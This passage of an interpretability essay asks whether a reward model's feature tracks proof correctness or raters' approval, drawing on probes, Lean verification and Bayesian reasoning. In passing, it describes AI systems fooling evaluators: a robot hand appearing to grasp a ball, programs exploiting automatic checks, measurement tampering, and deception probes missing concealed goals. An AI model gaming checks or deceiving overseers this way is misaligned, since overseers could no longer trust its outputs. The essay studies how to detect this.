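The raters and the checker agree on 200 proofs, and the feature matches their shared verdict on 182 of them. This would be expected whether the feature tracks validity or the raters' approval. On the 100 proofs that the raters misjudged, the feature matches the checker 78 times. It is low on 48 flawed proofs that the raters accepted and high on 30 valid ones that they rejected. A feature that tracked the raters' approval should have been mostly high on the flawed proofs they accepted and mostly low on the valid ones they rejected.

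The opposite result would be harder to interpret. Like Lu's results, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may pick up a model's own belief. If the model missed the same flaws the raters missed, even its best estimate of correctness would match their verdicts.

Researchers would also have to fix the feature's direction before looking at the misjudged proofs. If they refitted it using the checker's verdicts, they would learn only that the information is somewhere in the network. Jayabahu recommends reporting a single frozen direction alongside refitted probes for a similar reason. The flawed and valid proofs should be alike in length, style and authorship, and the verdicts should be newer than the model's training text, so the model can't have read them.

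No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this test on a reward model's features, or on a correctness probe with proofs that raters misjudged.

### The nearest experiments

Some researchers have the independent verdicts but not the raters' mistakes. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal direction that separates programs that pass their tests from programs that fail. One task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, but a language model's program went through the odd positions instead. CodeLlama gave this wrong program a higher probability than the correct one, while the direction ranked the correct one higher.

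Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, found such directions to be fragile. With the best set-up on one benchmark, the direction from the model Mistral picked the correct program out of four 73.5% of the time. This fell to 36.3% when they fitted the direction on programs from a different benchmark, and to 24.6%, about the same as guessing, when they used synthetic tasks. They also fitted a direction on pairs of programs that differ only in the fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. On the same benchmark, this direction separated new pairs accurately but did not transfer to the benchmark's own candidate programs.

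Authorship could explain part of this. In the original pairs, the correct program is always the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong one always comes from a language model, so a direction that tracks who wrote the program would also do well. Executed tests give reliable labels, but they don't separate correctness from authorship.

Reward models can also be trained on independent verdicts instead of approval. *HSRM* (2026) describes a reward model that takes a language model's hidden states as input and is trained on labels for whether a solution's final answer matches the known one. There is less reason to interpret a feature in such a model as predicted approval, because the model wasn't trained to predict it. However, the labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still counts as correct.

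Another partial result comes from work cited in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). A probe refitted after reinforcement learning still distinguished honest programs from ones that exploit an automatic check instead of solving the task, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. The refitting needed labels for which programs were which, so the result shows that the network keeps the distinction, but not that researchers could have identified the right direction beforehand.

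The older paper *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* has the design closest to the proposed test. It freezes a network that predicts sensor readings, trains a new probe on a small trusted set, and tests whether the probe captures what really happened or just predicts the readings. Replacing the sensor readings with raters' approval would make this a test of a reward model.

The closest result uses historical claims that later science has settled. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* sorts statements by whether they are true and whether people of a given era believed them. For example, people once believed the false claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe gave average scores of +0.41 to truths that people accepted at the time, −1.10 to falsehoods they believed and −0.97 to falsehoods they rejected. Truths they rejected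 scored 0.24 lower than truths they accepted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The probe clearly doesn't track what people believed at the time, though it could still be tracking what well-informed people accept now. Claims settled after a model's training would make a better test.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement is the one the mathematician meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum as an example. A Lean version that does not require the set to be non-empty is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. A version with its quantifiers in the wrong order is trivially true, because it requires only that for each point some point is at least as high, and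 every point is as high as itself.

Such mistakes have been common. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also had their meaning judged correct by two language models. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. Newer models do far better. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a further review classified only 4 of 54 rejections as translation errors. That review relied partly on Claude Opus 5.5 itself, though Zhang and colleagues had first validated the procedure on human labels.

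Errors also get into collections that people treat as reliable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as theorems with counterexamples. Some problems come from Lean's conventions, which define 2 divided by 0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. A bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug.

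The flawed proofs in the table would be the hardest to label. As *FaithSieve* (2026) points out, a failed or timed-out attempt to prove something in Lean is inconclusive. The original proof might be wrong, or the attempt might not have been good enough. A proof can also have a gap even when its theorem is true. To label a proof "flawed", researchers would usually have to find the step that fails and confirm that the proof needs it.

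Automatic translation into Lean adds its own bias. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts found that the Lean version misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps in students' proofs, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, often because the system had repaired the student's mistake to make the code compile. If this happens to a flawed proof that the raters rightly rejected, the proof is labelled valid and the raters appear to be wrong. A feature that really tracks correctness will be low on the original proof, so it will appear to share their error.

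Automatic checks are also limited in what they can detect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a small task in which the correct answer is a string of twelve digits, each 1 or 2, but the checker looks only at the last two. It therefore accepts 1,024 of the 4,096 possible strings, though only one is correct. A feature trained on this checker's verdicts could match them perfectly and still be almost useless for identifying the correct answer.

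Experts with more time avoid some of these problems but don't always agree. When several graders marked the same attempts at research-level proofs for *IMProofBench* (2025), they agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the final result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the logic was wrong. Most subjects have no proof checker, so applying the result to those subjects would again mean trusting a feature to carry over from one subject to another.

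### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Another approach keeps the same horizon and tries to work out what evaluators thought they were approving. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts with the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the approval to grasping.

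In their theory, people value an outcome by its features. Let $R_\omega$ be how much a person values feature $\omega$, $\lambda_\omega$ how much of it is really present, and $\epsilon_\omega$ how much of it the person believes is present. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega.$$

Suppose raters value correctness at 5 and polish at 1. They believe two answers are correct and give 6 to the polished one and 5 to the plain one. Those scores are enough to recover both values. If they then give 6 to a polished proof that is wrong, its true value is 1, but an ordinary reward model would learn to predict 6.

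The method needs the raters' beliefs to vary enough. If they think every polished answer is correct and every plain one is wrong, the only scores are 6 and 0, and nobody can tell how much of the 6 is for correctness rather than polish. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains, and work out the conditions for completeness.

However, developers can arrive at the true value of 1 only if they already know that the proof is wrong. The basic theory assumes that they know which features are really present, but it also lists the correctness of a proof as a feature that humans may be unable to judge. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large pretrained model, as long as a linear map connects them to the features people care about. Developers would not need to name each feature, but they would need one description of what happened and another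 of what the rater believed. Getting both is hard for the same reason that correctness is hard to tell from approval. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré call it preliminary.

### One counterexample or a change in the odds

Better checks make a name more credible without making it certain, and people disagree about whether that is enough. Christiano and colleagues use a strict standard. They treat research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it fails. A plausible case is enough to reject the method, however unlikely, provided that the model understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer that it knows is wrong.

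They have practical reasons for this. A method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another, and imagined cases are quicker to study than real networks. By this standard, a result like the one in the table could never justify calling the feature "correctness" for proofs in general, because a feature that simulates whoever supplied the verdicts would also fit the result.

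Formal proofs are a partial exception. Bugs aside, a proof that the Lean kernel would accept is a valid proof of the formal statement, so a feature that perfectly predicted whether the kernel would accept a proof would be a correctness feature. With informal proofs, it is still doubtful whether a feature tracks correctness, because somebody has to translate the statement into formal language.

Under a lower standard of proof, a feature's name is a hypothesis that evidence can make more or less likely. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, checkable examples left the odds unchanged because both readings predicted them equally well, giving a *likelihood ratio* of 1. Misjudged proofs can have a different ratio. Suppose a correctness feature would produce a result like the one in the table with probability 0.8, and an approval feature with probability 0.2. The ratio is then 4 to 1, so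 someone who started with even odds should become 80% confident that the feature tracks correctness, and someone who started at 10% should become about 31% confident.

The ratio is only 4, despite 78 matches out of 100, because the proofs are not independent. If each counted as a separate 4-to-1 test, the 78 matches and 22 mismatches would give odds of $4^{56}$ to 1. But a quirk of style could produce the whole pattern if, for instance, most of the flawed proofs came from the same language model. The 0.2 is mainly an allowance for explanations like this, and another thousand proofs from the same source wouldn't reduce it. A different kind of test might, such as one using programs whose bugs were found only after people had approved them. If that test had unrelated weaknesses and also gave 4 to 1, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%.

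These figures also leave out the possibility that the feature tracks the approval of a better-informed judge. Suppose a researcher gives equal chances to correctness, ordinary approval and expert approval, and expert approval predicts the result as well as correctness does. After the first test, ordinary approval falls from 33% to 11%, while correctness and expert approval each rise to 44%. The test provides evidence against ordinary approval but doesn't change the odds between correctness and expert approval.

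Whether 44% or 80% is enough depends on the use. It could easily be enough for deciding which proofs to send to a slow and expensive checker, where a mistake wastes some time. Training a model to raise the feature is much riskier, because training favours any answer on which the feature is high, including answers where the feature is wrong. *Honesty Is a Race* does cite an encouraging finding that a probe stayed largely reliable when its score was part of the training signal, as long as the training could not adjust the network directly through the probe.

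### Convincing other people

A researcher's own confidence in a feature may not persuade anybody else. Redwood Research considers a method that uses an AI's internals to show that some action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. If people still couldn't see how the action would cause any harm after an explanation, Redwood doubts that they would take costly steps, such as withdrawing the AI from use, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It expects the same response to a suspicious reading from a deception probe. To persuade people to take such steps, the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many of them can understand.

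Redwood offers no experiment to support this prediction about how people react. The Riemann hypothesis shows that people can trust a verdict on a proof that no human has written out. But Lean's kernel applies fixed rules that people can inspect, and a probe's verdict has no comparable guarantee.

Redwood still sees several uses for internal evidence. It can lead researchers to an input on which an AI does something plainly bad, help people see why an action is bad, or support one explanation of behaviour they have already observed. Staff who find the evidence convincing can take their own precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on it.

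The first of these uses suits a correctness feature well. When the feature is low on a proof that raters accepted, researchers can look for a flaw with Lean or with a patient expert. If they find one, they can show it to anyone without asking them to trust the feature. Each flaw found this way is also a new case in which the feature was right and the raters were wrong. A record of these cases would gradually support calling it a correctness feature, provided that researchers also recorded the false alarms.

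### Finding a bad feature and failing to find one

Finding a feature is usually more informative than failing to find one. If researchers find a feature that raises the reward for convincing mistakes, they can test it by predicting which wrong answers will score well. If they find nothing, the feature may still exist in another layer, in a non-linear form or spread over many directions. Their probe may also have measured the wrong thing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) calibrates some of its probes on contrasts such as "I told the truth" and "I am concealing my true goal". As the title suggests, probes like these may miss a model that does harm without representing itself as concealing anything.

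Suppose a reward model has a 50% chance of containing a harmful approval feature. Suppose also that a search would find the feature half the time if it exists and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of $0.5/0.05 = 10$ and raises the probability from 50% to 91%, while a negative result has a ratio of $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$ and lowers it only to about 34%.

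The advantage of a find disappears if false alarms are common. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, a find would raise the probability only from 50% to 56%. Redwood warns that enough optimisation pressure might make any model look misaligned. Similarly, a researcher who tries thousands of directions can probably find one that looks like approval in any reward model. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers could run the same search on a model trained on an answer key, where a feature for the raters' approval is much less likely to exist.
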